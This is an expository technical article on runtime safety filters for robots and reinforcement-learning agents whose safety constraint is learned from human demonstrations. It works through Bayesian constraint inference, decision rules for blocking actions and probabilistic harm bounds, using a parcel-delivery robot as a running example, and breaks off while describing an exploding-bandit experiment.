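# Runtime filters that block or replace actions when the safety constraint is learned and uncertain

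## What a runtime filter does and what it may be unsure of

A runtime filter sits between a controller and the machinery that carries out its commands. It checks each proposed action before execution and passes, blocks or changes it. Control engineers use such filters on robots and vehicles. Researchers also use them in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, to keep the trials from doing damage. Usually someone has specified in advance what the filter must prevent. If nobody has, the rule must be learned by observing how people behave, which is harder.

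Suppose a robot carries parcels through the ground floor of an office building. Before it went into service, staff drove it by remote control for some weeks. In the recordings, every driver steers round one patch of floor near the lifts, although driving straight across it would be shorter, and nobody noted why. The tiles there may be loose, people may step out of the lifts there during working hours, or a display stand may have been there during those weeks and since been removed. The robot's new controller, trained to deliver fast, now proposes to drive straight across. The filter must pass or refuse that action within a fraction of a second, and the recordings alone do not show which is right.

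### From a proposed action to an executed one

A state describes the robot and its surroundings in enough detail to predict what comes next. It might include the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and where people are. An action is a command the robot can give at one instant, such as a steering angle. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the reward is a number that scores each step. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of the states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

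*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) treats the filter as a function φ that takes a state x and a proposed action u and returns the action to execute. If the filter allows the proposed action, φ(x, u) = u. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into three parts: a monitor that decides whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe by itself, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the monitor flags it. The intervention may remove actions from the policy's options in advance, replace the proposed action with another, or adjust it to the nearest permitted action.

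The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. If the monitor allows the proposed action, the next state also has this property. If the monitor blocks the action, the fallback acts instead, and the next state again has the property. The guarantee therefore depends on what "safe" means for a single state, and the obvious definition is wrong.

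### The failure set and the safe set

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The car has not crashed yet, but even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second.

The failure set contains the states in which the constraint is already broken, here those in which the car has reached the wall. All other states form the constraint set. The car at 20 metres is still in the constraint set but not in the safe set, which contains only states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. Control theorists call such a set controlled-invariant because a system that starts in it can be kept in it. For this car, the safe set consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v² / 16, where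 v is the speed.

Suppose a filter runs ten times a second and tests only whether the next state is a crash. When the car is 20 metres from the wall, the filter allows the command "hold your speed", because the next state is 18 metres from the wall. It keeps allowing that command until fewer than 2 metres remain. Looking one step ahead is enough if the filter instead tests whether the next state lies in the safe set, though computing that set is the hard part. The filter then blocks the command to hold 20 metres per second as soon as the gap falls below 27 metres, because after another 2 metres the car would have less than the 25 it needs to stop.

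When there are finitely many states, the computation works backwards from the unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes it for a drone flying among buildings, with the wind as an opponent. The algorithm starts with a list of the collision states. It then adds every state from which the wind can push the drone into a listed state, whatever the drone does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the model. The listed states form the backward reachable tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner also tends to recover this tube from safe demonstrations.

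A safe set need not be the largest one possible. Hsu and colleagues point out that in a static environment, the collision-free positions at rest form a valid safe set, but a robot confined to it can never move. There is a unique maximal safe set, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the "viability kernel". A filter built on it overrides only actions that would immediately take the system outside it, while a filter built on a smaller safe set is just as safe but refuses more actions.

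### Where filters came from

The term "shield" comes from computer science, where Bloem and others proposed in 2015 to attach a small synthesised program to a reactive system, one that responds continually to inputs, to correct outputs that would break a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. Its specifications are formulas of linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A formula can require that a water tank never fall below one litre, or that a valve, once opened, stay open for at least three seconds. An algorithm uses the formula and a coarse finite model of the environment to compute a winning strategy in a game against that environment, and this strategy becomes the shield. The shield has to plan ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must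 slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect. Alshiekh and colleagues also asked for minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids only actions that could endanger safety.

Control engineers developed a parallel method, called safety filters, for systems with continuous states such as speed and angle. Safety filters use reachability calculations or barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach the edge of a safe set. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes shielding as the counterpart of safety filters and of "simplex" architectures, which add a fail-safe mechanism to a learning-based system.

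Both lines of work began with a constraint that a person had supplied. Wang and colleagues use the running example of a small vehicle on a race track, where the constraint set consists of the track boundaries, a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and a bound on the turning rate. The mathematics that follows is demanding, but the constraint can be written in one line and nobody has reason to doubt it.

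### Three kinds of uncertainty

A filter can be wrong about how the world responds to an action, what state the system is in, and what is forbidden. For the parcel robot, these separate errors could be about how far the wheels slide on polished stone, whether what looks like open space on camera is a glass door, and whether the patch by the lifts is off limits.

Researchers have studied uncertainty about how the system responds to actions more than any other kind. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use sampled transitions to build a set of values for each unknown transition probability that contains the true value with high confidence. Their shield allows exactly the policies that keep the probability of breaking the safety rule under a chosen limit for every combination of values in these sets. As samples accumulate, the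 sets shrink and the shield allows more policies.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) addresses uncertainty about the state. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the dynamics are known exactly but that a learned perception system sometimes misreads the scene. They use labelled data to put intervals around the misreading rates. At runtime, their filter tracks a set of beliefs, each a probability distribution over the possible true states. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the set.

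As is typical, both papers take the rule as an input. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from a given temporal-logic formula and state labels, and Scarbro and Mangal start from a designated set of safe states. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) does allow for the third kind of doubt. In its general formulation, the dynamics, objective and constraints each have a known part and a part to learn from data. But the surveyed methods that usually start without known constraints only encourage safe behaviour, which is the weakest of the survey's three levels of safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also lists constraints among the things that may be unknown. According to *AnySafe* (2025), most existing safety filters assume a fixed constraint. Its own method lets a user change the constraint at runtime by supplying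 an image of an undesirable state, so a person still states the rule.

Results for uncertain dynamics do not automatically carry over to an uncertain constraint. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues works backwards from a list of violating states, each of which has a failure probability of exactly 1. If the patch of floor is missing from that list, the calculation does not count crossing it as a violation, and the shield permits the crossing with full statistical confidence. The theorem still holds, but it bounds the probability of reaching a listed state rather than the probability of violating the true constraint.

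More data of the same sort would not help either. Each time the robot drives, it observes how its wheels respond, so its estimates of the dynamics improve with use. But it doesn't learn whether it was allowed to be there unless the violation leaves a visible trace or a person objects. Its estimate of the probability that the patch is forbidden can therefore stay the same even after a thousand uneventful crossings.

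The probability of at least one violation over repeated crossings also differs between the two cases. Suppose the robot has a 5 percent chance of skidding into somebody on each crossing, independently each time. Over 100 crossings, the expected number of accidents is 5, and the probability of at least one is above 99 percent. Now suppose instead that there is a 5 percent probability that the patch is forbidden. The expected number of violations over 100 crossings is again 5, but the probability of at least one is only 5 percent, because either all 100 crossings are violations or none are. A limit on risk per step treats these situations as equal, even though one may be worse than the other.

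One can turn uncertainty about the constraint into uncertainty about the state by adding the true constraint to the state as a hidden component that never changes. Methods like Scarbro and Mangal's address uncertainty about the state, but their misreading rates come from examples in which the true state is recorded. The parcel robot has no set of buildings with the true rules recorded, so the probability that the drivers would make a detour under each candidate rule has to come from an assumption about how people drive.

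### What the filter holds, and how it errs

When the constraint is learned from data, the filter holds a posterior, which is the probability of each candidate constraint given the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability before the data by the probability of the recordings under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the parcel robot's case, loose tiles, lift traffic and the vanished display stand all predict the detours about equally well, provided the staff drove during working hours. The relative probabilities of these three candidates then stay the same, however many recordings there are.

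If those proportions are 0.5 for the tiles, 0.3 for the lift traffic and 0.2 for the stand, the crossing is forbidden with probability 0.8 at 11 a.m. and 0.5 at 3 a.m., when nobody is in the lifts. A filter that refuses any action more than 60 percent likely to be forbidden stops the robot by day and lets it cross at night. If the tiles are loose, each night crossing is a false permit, a forbidden action that the filter lets through. If the stand was the reason, each daytime refusal is a false block, a harmless action that the filter stops or changes. Lowering the limit to 40 percent prevents the false permits at night, but adds false blocks at night if the tiles are sound.

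Conservatism is the amount of harmless behaviour that the filter prevents. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that ended up taking the off-ramp after failing to find a safe enough gap in moderately busy traffic. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines conservatism precisely for a filter that tests a proposal by sampling possible future control sequences. The filter is ε-restrictive if it intervenes only when the probability of drawing a safe sequence is at most ε. At ε = 0, it intervenes only when no safe continuation exists.

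That definition takes the failure set as given. When the constraint is learned, false blocks have two causes. The safe set may be smaller than the largest one possible under that constraint, or the constraint itself may forbid too much. Better computation fixes only the first problem, so a filter can be least restrictive in the formal sense and still keep a robot off a safe floor.

### Filtering compared with training on a cost

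An alternative to a filter is to train the policy to respect the constraint. This is usually framed as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy maximises reward while keeping the expected total of some cost c within a limit d. Let c be 1 for every crossing of the patch, and let d be 0.01 per delivery. A policy that crosses once on one delivery in a hundred then satisfies the constraint, but the constraint does not prevent a crossing on the current delivery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) rejects such methods for highly safety-critical uses because they guarantee constraint satisfaction only in expectation. Many of them also leave the early trials unprotected, when the policy has not yet learned what incurs the cost.

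A filter acts on each proposed action from the first trial. It is independent of the policy, as Schoellig and colleagues note, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy and keep the filter.

These advantages improve enforcement but add no knowledge of the constraint. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield gives no protection against reaching it. A policy trained on the same mistaken cost would do no better. The filter does worse than such a policy when the learned constraint wrongly forbids something safe. If it forbids the only corridor to the post room, a robot behind a strict filter never delivers there, whereas a policy trained on a cost budget can use some of the budget to get through.

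## Learning a constraint model that a filter can use

Inverse constraint learning, also known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning, takes demonstrations and a known reward function and looks for a constraint that would explain the demonstrations. For example, a driver who steers the parcel robot round the patch by the lifts loses time. If the driver is competent and wants to deliver fast, a rule against crossing the patch would explain the detour.

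### How much one detour proves

Most methods assume that an expert chooses among the permitted routes at random, with better routes more likely. Under a constraint C, a route τ has probability exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C) if it obeys C, and 0 if it does not. Here r(τ) is the total reward of the route, β measures how reliably the expert prefers better routes, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a tempting route removes a large term from Z(C), which makes every remaining route more probable. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior of C after demonstrations D:

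P(C | D) = P(D | C) P(C) / Σ P(D | C′) P(C′), where the sum runs over all candidates C′.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives every candidate constraint the same prior probability, so the most probable constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

Suppose the parcel robot has only two routes, a straight one that takes 10 seconds and a detour that takes 12. The reward is minus the time in seconds, β is 1, and the prior probability that the patch is forbidden is 0.1. A driver takes the detour with probability e⁻¹² / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), or about 0.12, if crossing is allowed, and with probability 1 if it is forbidden. After one detour, the posterior probability that the patch is forbidden is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.12), which is 0.48. A second detour raises it to 0.89 and a third to 0.985.

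The more time a detour adds, the stronger the evidence that the patch is forbidden. A single detour that adds half a second raises the probability from 0.1 to only 0.23, while one that adds five seconds raises it to 0.94. If the patch lies in a corner that no sensible route would cross, the recordings are equally likely whether or not it is forbidden, and the probability stays at 0.1.

One recorded crossing has the opposite effect, because the model gives a forbidden route probability 0. The crossing therefore rules out the constraint, however many detours came before it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless driver in a hundred can keep it from learning a real rule.

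### Keeping the uncertainty

A filter that stores only the most probable constraint treats the patch the same after two detours as after twenty. It needs some record of the posterior to tell these cases apart. Listing every candidate constraint soon becomes impossible, because a floor of 100 tiles has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of forbidden tiles.

One solution is to draw samples. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) infers a probability distribution over constraints, and can learn from fragments of trajectories and from suboptimal demonstrations. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes a related sampler that learns from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations. It starts with a random guess about which features of the environment are constraints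 and how large a penalty each carries. At each step it either changes whether one feature counts as a constraint or slightly changes one penalty. If the change makes the rankings more likely, the sampler keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old. Over many steps, the sampler visits each candidate roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Using rankings also reduces computation, because it avoids training a new policy at every iteration, as many methods that learn from demonstrations must do.

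Samples are useful to a filter because each one is a complete map of what is forbidden. If 300 of 1,000 sampled maps forbid a patch, the filter can estimate the probability that it is forbidden as 0.3. It can also calculate the risk of a route that crosses several patches. Suppose two patches are each forbidden in 300 maps. A route across both breaks a rule with probability 0.3 if the same maps forbid both patches, and 0.6 if no map forbids both. Papadimitriou and Brown's algorithm returns only the most probable set of constraints and penalties, so a filter designer would have to save the samples as the algorithm runs.

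*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses a variational method, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. The method assigns each state-action pair a feasibility between 0 and 1 and represents uncertainty about it with a beta distribution, whose two parameters act roughly as counts of evidence for and against feasibility. A neural network outputs both parameters. It is trained to make the demonstrations likely, with a penalty for moving the distribution far from the prior.

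At runtime, the filter needs only one pass through this network per proposed action. But the network gives each action its own distribution, so the filter no longer has information about whether two doubtful patches are likely to be forbidden together. The width of the distribution is also least reliable outside the training data, where the filter needs it most. The penalty for departing from the prior applies only at states and actions in the training data, so elsewhere the width depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

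### Why the mean is not enough

Many methods infer a distribution but return only its mean. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that the mean does not reflect how many demonstrations support it. Beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second rests on about ten times as much evidence. The mean would be enough for a single decision with known losses, but a filter makes the same decision repeatedly, and a wide distribution shows that more demonstrations could change the answer.

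A small grid experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of estimate can matter, though its posterior is over rewards rather than constraints. After a single demonstration, the reward of one tile remained unknown. A planner that used the posterior mean valued the route through that tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it went through. When the planner instead used the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the route through the tile fell to 2.7, so the planner went around.

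Subramanian and colleagues put a beta distribution on φ(τ), the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory τ safe. For a confidence level λ, they use a quantile of this distribution, the largest value φ* such that φ(τ) is at least φ* with probability λ. At λ = 90 percent, φ* is about 0.77 for a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, and about 0.86 for one with parameters 90 and 10. A filter that requires φ* to be at least 0.8 blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second. A filter that used the mean would allow it in both, because both distributions have a mean of 0.9.

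They tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks. With λ at 70 percent, fewer than 30 percent of trajectories violated the true constraint on four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method performed poorly. On a simulated walking robot with λ at 80 percent, violations fell below 20 percent with 100, 200 or 300 expert trajectories, and the reward rose with the number of trajectories. Raising λ from 30 to 90 percent with 150 trajectories reduced both violations and reward. Additional demonstrations therefore recover some of the reward lost at a high confidence level.

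These results do not verify the confidence level λ, which is the claimed probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The experiments measured how many trajectories had violations, and a learned constraint that is slightly too loose could lead to a violation on almost every trajectory. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a policy free of violations and that they assume infallible experts. Their network also compares each new trajectory with every recorded one, which would be slow inside a filter with a large set of demonstrations.

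### Sets of constraints that fit the demonstrations

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, assume instead that each expert demonstration is approximately locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. They discard any candidate constraint that the demonstration breaks and any that would have allowed a small change to improve it. The remaining candidates keep their relative prior probabilities.

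If a driver skims the near edge of the patch, for example, the survivors all have an edge there but may differ in how far the patch extends on the other side. Chou and colleagues describe obstacles as unions of boxes, which lets their algorithm find all the survivors in finite time. Each state is then safe under every survivor, unsafe under every survivor, or safe under some and unsafe under others. A filter could pass actions that lead to the first kind of state, refuse those that lead to the second, and use the posterior only for the third.

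Chou and colleagues built a planner rather than a filter, but their results show what happens when a robot treats all disputed states alike. They simulated a quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown extent, after a single demonstration. Their planner, which weighed the surviving candidates, violated a constraint an average of 0.54 times per run, compared with 9.10 for an optimistic planner that avoided only the certainly unsafe states. In a maze with five uncertain obstacles, their planner's average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner confined to the certainly safe states. They drew the true constraints in these comparisons from the surviving candidates, so the figures apply only to cases where the true constraint is among them.

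### The learned boundary marks where failure becomes inevitable

A competent driver also avoids some states outside the failure set. The car from the previous section needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a safe driver will never be recorded at that speed within 25 metres of the wall. A learner cannot tell from the recordings whether the driver wants to avoid only the wall or every state in which a crash is already inevitable.

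Qadri and colleagues prove in a lemma that an expert maximising some objective has the same allowed policies, and the same best ones, whether the expert must avoid only the failure set or the whole backward reachable tube. The tube contains the failure set, so an expert who stays out of the tube also avoids the failure set. Conversely, an expert who avoids the failure set can never enter the tube, because failure is unavoidable from there.

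Their theorem describes what a learner infers from such an expert. The learner first trains a policy with no constraint, then trains a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. The best possible classifier gives each state the score log(ρ_L / ρ_E), where ρ_L and ρ_E are how often the learner and the expert visit it. The expert never enters the tube, so ρ_E is zero and the score is infinite there. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the score is finite outside it, so the tube is exactly the set of states with infinite scores.

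The theorem thus requires an exact solver, a classifier that can represent any function of the state, and an expert whose behaviour is random enough to cover the entire safe set. Qadri and colleagues concede that the last requirement is hard to meet in practice. Full coverage is more plausible with demonstrations of many tasks, if the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint.

Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The agile version could choose control values for speed and turning rate between −1.5 and 1.5, and the less agile version between −0.7 and 0.7. For each version, they trained expert policies that knew the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations from them, with varied starts and goals. They then compared the learned constraint with a tube computed numerically on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The learned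 constraint resembled the tube in both cases, and the tube was larger for the less agile car. They attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations covered poorly. The experiments cover one simulated system with three state variables, but the lemma does not depend on these results.

The result also explains why researchers could mistake the learned set for the failure set. A very agile robot can turn or stop almost at once, so its tube is hardly larger than the obstacle.

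If the learned set is accurate, a filter on the demonstrator's own machine can check each next state against it, and nobody has to compute a tube from a known failure set first. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) goes further and trains a barrier function from inferred constraints.

### Moving the constraint to another machine

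The tube depends on the brakes, so a boundary learned on one vehicle may be wrong for another. Suppose an engineer installs the learned boundary on a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². That car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the filter doesn't intervene until the car is 25 metres from the wall. Even with full braking, the car then hits the wall at about 12 m/s. On a car that can brake at 10 m/s², the same filter is too cautious, because it intervenes at 25 metres when 20 would be enough.

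An engineer might try to correct this by treating the learned set as a failure set and computing a new tube for the new machine. Qadri and colleagues warn that the result can be needlessly large, including when the new machine is less agile than the old one. For a less agile machine, however, they show only that the new set contains the correct tube. If the learned tube is exact and lies inside the new machine's own tube, the new set equals the correct tube, because a machine that can avoid failure forever can do so without entering its own tube, and therefore without entering the learned tube inside it. For the car with weak brakes, the second computation gives the correct boundary, v² / 10.

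The new set does become too large when neither machine is better in every respect. Suppose the new robot brakes better than the old one but turns less sharply. Some states in the learned tube are harmless for the new robot, yet the second computation adds states from which it cannot avoid them. Errors in the learned set spread in the same way. If the learner wrongly marks a patch of safe floor as forbidden, the computation adds a stopping distance around it. For a parcel robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second, this blocks another 2 metres of floor in front of the patch. If the new robot has stronger brakes and otherwise equal abilities, the second computation leaves an exact learned tube unchanged, so states that the stronger brakes make safe remain blocked.

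Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. These states should approximate the failure set, which an engineer could use to compute a tube for any machine. They leave testing this to future work.

Carrying over a constraint to a new environment may still be safer than the main alternative, adding the inferred rule to the reward as a penalty. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such reward corrections are simpler to learn but may fail to keep a policy safe in a new environment. A larger reward there can outweigh the penalty, whereas a filter blocks a forbidden action regardless of the reward.

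### Unvisited places, habits and wrong rewards

The classifier in the theorem gives an infinite score to any state that the expert never visits, whatever the reason. Liu and colleagues consider this sensible and write that locations no expert visited must be unsafe. The method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) only gives unvisited states a lower value, because their safety is uncertain, and still looks for actions that lead from them back to safety.

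*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) tests a method that adds constraints one at a time, using 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world. The fifth constraint the method added was true, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The method also missed the true constraints beyond that edge. A filter built on this model would block safe actions at the edge and permit actions that violate the missed constraints beyond it.

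The worked example suggests a better rule, which is to treat an unvisited place as suspicious only if crossing it would have saved some driver a worthwhile amount of time. Otherwise, its probability of being unsafe should stay at the designer's prior, which then determines what the filter does there. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses posterior samples to find what the existing demonstrations leave uncertain and to decide which new demonstrations to request.

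Habit is harder to detect, because it produces the same detours as a rule would. Suppose an instructor taught all the drivers to go round the patch, for no reason that still applies. If the filter considers only "forbidden" and "free to choose", twenty detours bring the probability of "forbidden" close to 1. If it also considers "allowed but avoided out of habit", with a prior probability of 0.05, and "forbidden" keeps its prior of 0.1, the probability of "forbidden" levels off at 0.1 / 0.15, or about 0.67. As with the loose tiles and the display stand, more detours by the same drivers cannot separate the two explanations. Recordings of drivers with a different instructor might change the probability, since those drivers would have no reason to share the habit.

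Mistakes in the assumed reward distort the inferred probability of a constraint. Suppose the tiles slow the wheels, so that the straight route takes 12 seconds, the same as the detour. A driver under no constraint would then take the detour half the time, and three detours should raise the probability of a constraint from 0.1 to only 0.47. A learner that still assumes 10 seconds computes 0.985, which leads the filter to wrongly block the straight route with high confidence. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods take the reward as given. The method of Chou and colleagues can also estimate unknown parameters of the cost, but each additional unknown tends to leave more candidates that fit the demonstrations.

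Some errors appear only during operation. In another simulation by Chou and colleagues, a robot arm reached around a shelf that the learner had modelled as a single box. The arm struck an object on a lower shelf, and no single box could fit both the demonstrations and the collision. The algorithm added a second box, recomputed the set of surviving constraints and planned a wider path to the goal. It could do this because the arm's sensors had detected the contact. The parcel robot may get no such signal when it crosses a patch that people merely wanted it to avoid, unless somebody presses the stop button.

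## Deciding whether to block a single action

The filter has to reach one decision from the many probabilities in a posterior. Suppose a technician has inspected the patch by the lifts and found nothing wrong, but did not lift the tiles. The posterior probability that the drivers detoured because of the display stand is now 0.70, because of lift traffic 0.25, and because of loose tiles 0.05. One evening the robot proposes to cross the patch. If the stand was the reason for the detours, crossing does harm with probability 0.01, as any drive might. If lift traffic was the reason, the probability is 0.06, because few people use the lifts at that hour. If the tiles are loose, it is 0.90. The filter blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.10.

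### One crossing under four rules

The simplest rule uses only the most probable hypothesis, here the display stand, so the estimate is 0.01 and the filter permits the crossing. A second rule uses the posterior average, which weights each harm probability by the posterior probability of its hypothesis. This gives 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.067, and the filter again permits the crossing.

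A more cautious rule multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by its harm probability, then takes the harm probability of the hypothesis with the largest product as the estimate. The products are 0.007 for the stand, 0.015 for lift traffic and 0.045 for loose tiles. Loose tiles have the largest product, so the estimate is 0.90 and the filter blocks the crossing.

The credible-set rule takes the highest harm probability among all hypotheses that are plausible enough. The filter ranks the hypotheses by posterior, then divides each posterior by the sum of itself and all those ranked above it. It admits a hypothesis if this ratio is at least α. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.95, or about 0.26, for lift traffic and 0.05 / 1.00, or 0.05, for loose tiles. An α of 0.10 therefore excludes loose tiles, while an α of 0.04 admits them.

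| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | 0.01 | permit |
| Posterior average | 0.067 | permit |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | 0.90 | block |
| Credible set, α = 0.10 | 0.06 | permit |
| Credible set, α = 0.04 | 0.90 | block |

A threshold of 0.10 on the posterior average amounts to treating harm as ten times as bad as a needless detour. But the average depends heavily on small probabilities. If loose tiles had a posterior of 0.09 instead of 0.05, the average would be 0.102 and the filter would block the crossing. Whether the posterior is 0.05 or 0.09 depends on how thorough the designer believes the technician's inspection was, which nobody has measured.

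With a cut-off of 0.04, the credible-set rule blocks the crossing whether the posterior probability of loose tiles is 0.05, 0.09 or 0.50. The decision therefore depends less on the exact posterior, but the designer has to justify the cut-off.

### A bound that holds eventually

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove one bound for the largest-product rule and a stronger one for the credible set. In their setting, a hypothesis describes how the data arise and gives a probability of harm for each proposed action. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, including the violation of an unwritten constraint.

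The bound for the largest-product rule assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution. The hypotheses must form a finite or countable list, each must predict a different distribution of observations, and the true hypothesis τ* must be on the list with a prior probability above 0. Then, with probability 1, there is a number N such that for every t ≥ N

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z₁:t) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Z₁:t).

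Here H = 1 means that harm occurs, x is the situation and the proposed action, Z₁:t are the first t observations, and τ̃ is a hypothesis with the largest product of its posterior probability and the probability of harm under it.

With enough data, the true hypothesis becomes and remains the most probable one. The posterior of τ̃ is then no higher than that of the true hypothesis, so τ̃ can have an equal or larger product of posterior and harm probability only if its harm probability is at least as high.

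The theorem does not give the size of N, and the rule can fail badly before N is reached. Suppose the tiles are loose, but the posteriors are 0.70 for the stand, 0.29 for lift traffic and 0.01 for loose tiles. Lift traffic now has the largest product, 0.017 against 0.009 for loose tiles. The filter therefore estimates the probability of harm as 0.06 and permits the crossing, although the true probability is 0.9.

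N may not exist for the parcel robot, because its three hypotheses all predict the same detours. This violates the assumption that each hypothesis predicts different observations.

### A bound that holds at all times

The credible-set bound requires neither independent observations nor hypotheses that predict different data. This matters for a filter, because the robot's own actions influence what it observes next. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true hypothesis and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. If α < δ P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times t and all proposed actions x_t,

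P(H_t = 1 | Z₁:t, τ*, x_t) ≤ max P(H_t = 1 | Z₁:t, τ_i, x_t),

where the maximum runs over the hypotheses τ_i in the credible set at time t.

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the maximum probability of harm over the set is at least the true probability. The proof therefore only has to show that the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to leave the set. The posteriors sum to at most 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the set. It is therefore enough to show that the true hypothesis's posterior is unlikely ever to fall below α.

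To see why, suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5 and gives the next driver a 50 percent chance of making a detour, while the other hypotheses together give 80 percent. The overall predicted chance is 65 percent. If the driver makes the detour, the posterior of the true hypothesis falls to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.65, or 0.38. If not, it rises to 0.71. The inverse of this posterior starts at 2 and becomes 2.6 after a detour and 1.4 otherwise. Its average is still 2, because the two outcomes are equally likely under the true hypothesis.

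Bengio and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When the data come from the true hypothesis, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the tiles are loose and that hypothesis had a prior of 0.10, the probability that its posterior ever falls below 0.005 is therefore at most 5 percent. This bound covers the robot's whole working life, with no correction for the number of observations.

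The condition on α is strict. In the example, a cut-off of α = 0.04 was low enough to block the crossing, but at δ = 0.05 the theorem applies only if the true hypothesis has a prior above 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. For the theorem to apply when loose tiles are the true hypothesis, with a prior of 0.10, α must be below 0.005. A designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so in practice α must be low enough for the least probable hypothesis that the filter should guard against.

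Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that needs no credible set. It is the largest product divided by δ P(i*), which here is 0.045 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 9. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound does not help the filter decide whether to block the action.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. Their bandit had 10 arms, and the agent could see which of ten features each arm had. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of counted features it had, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeded a fixed level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended.

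The explosion level was about the expected reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. The agent began with equal probabilities for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, updated them after each reward and tended to choose arms with high expected rewards. A filter removed any arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a threshold C. If it removed every arm, the episode ended.

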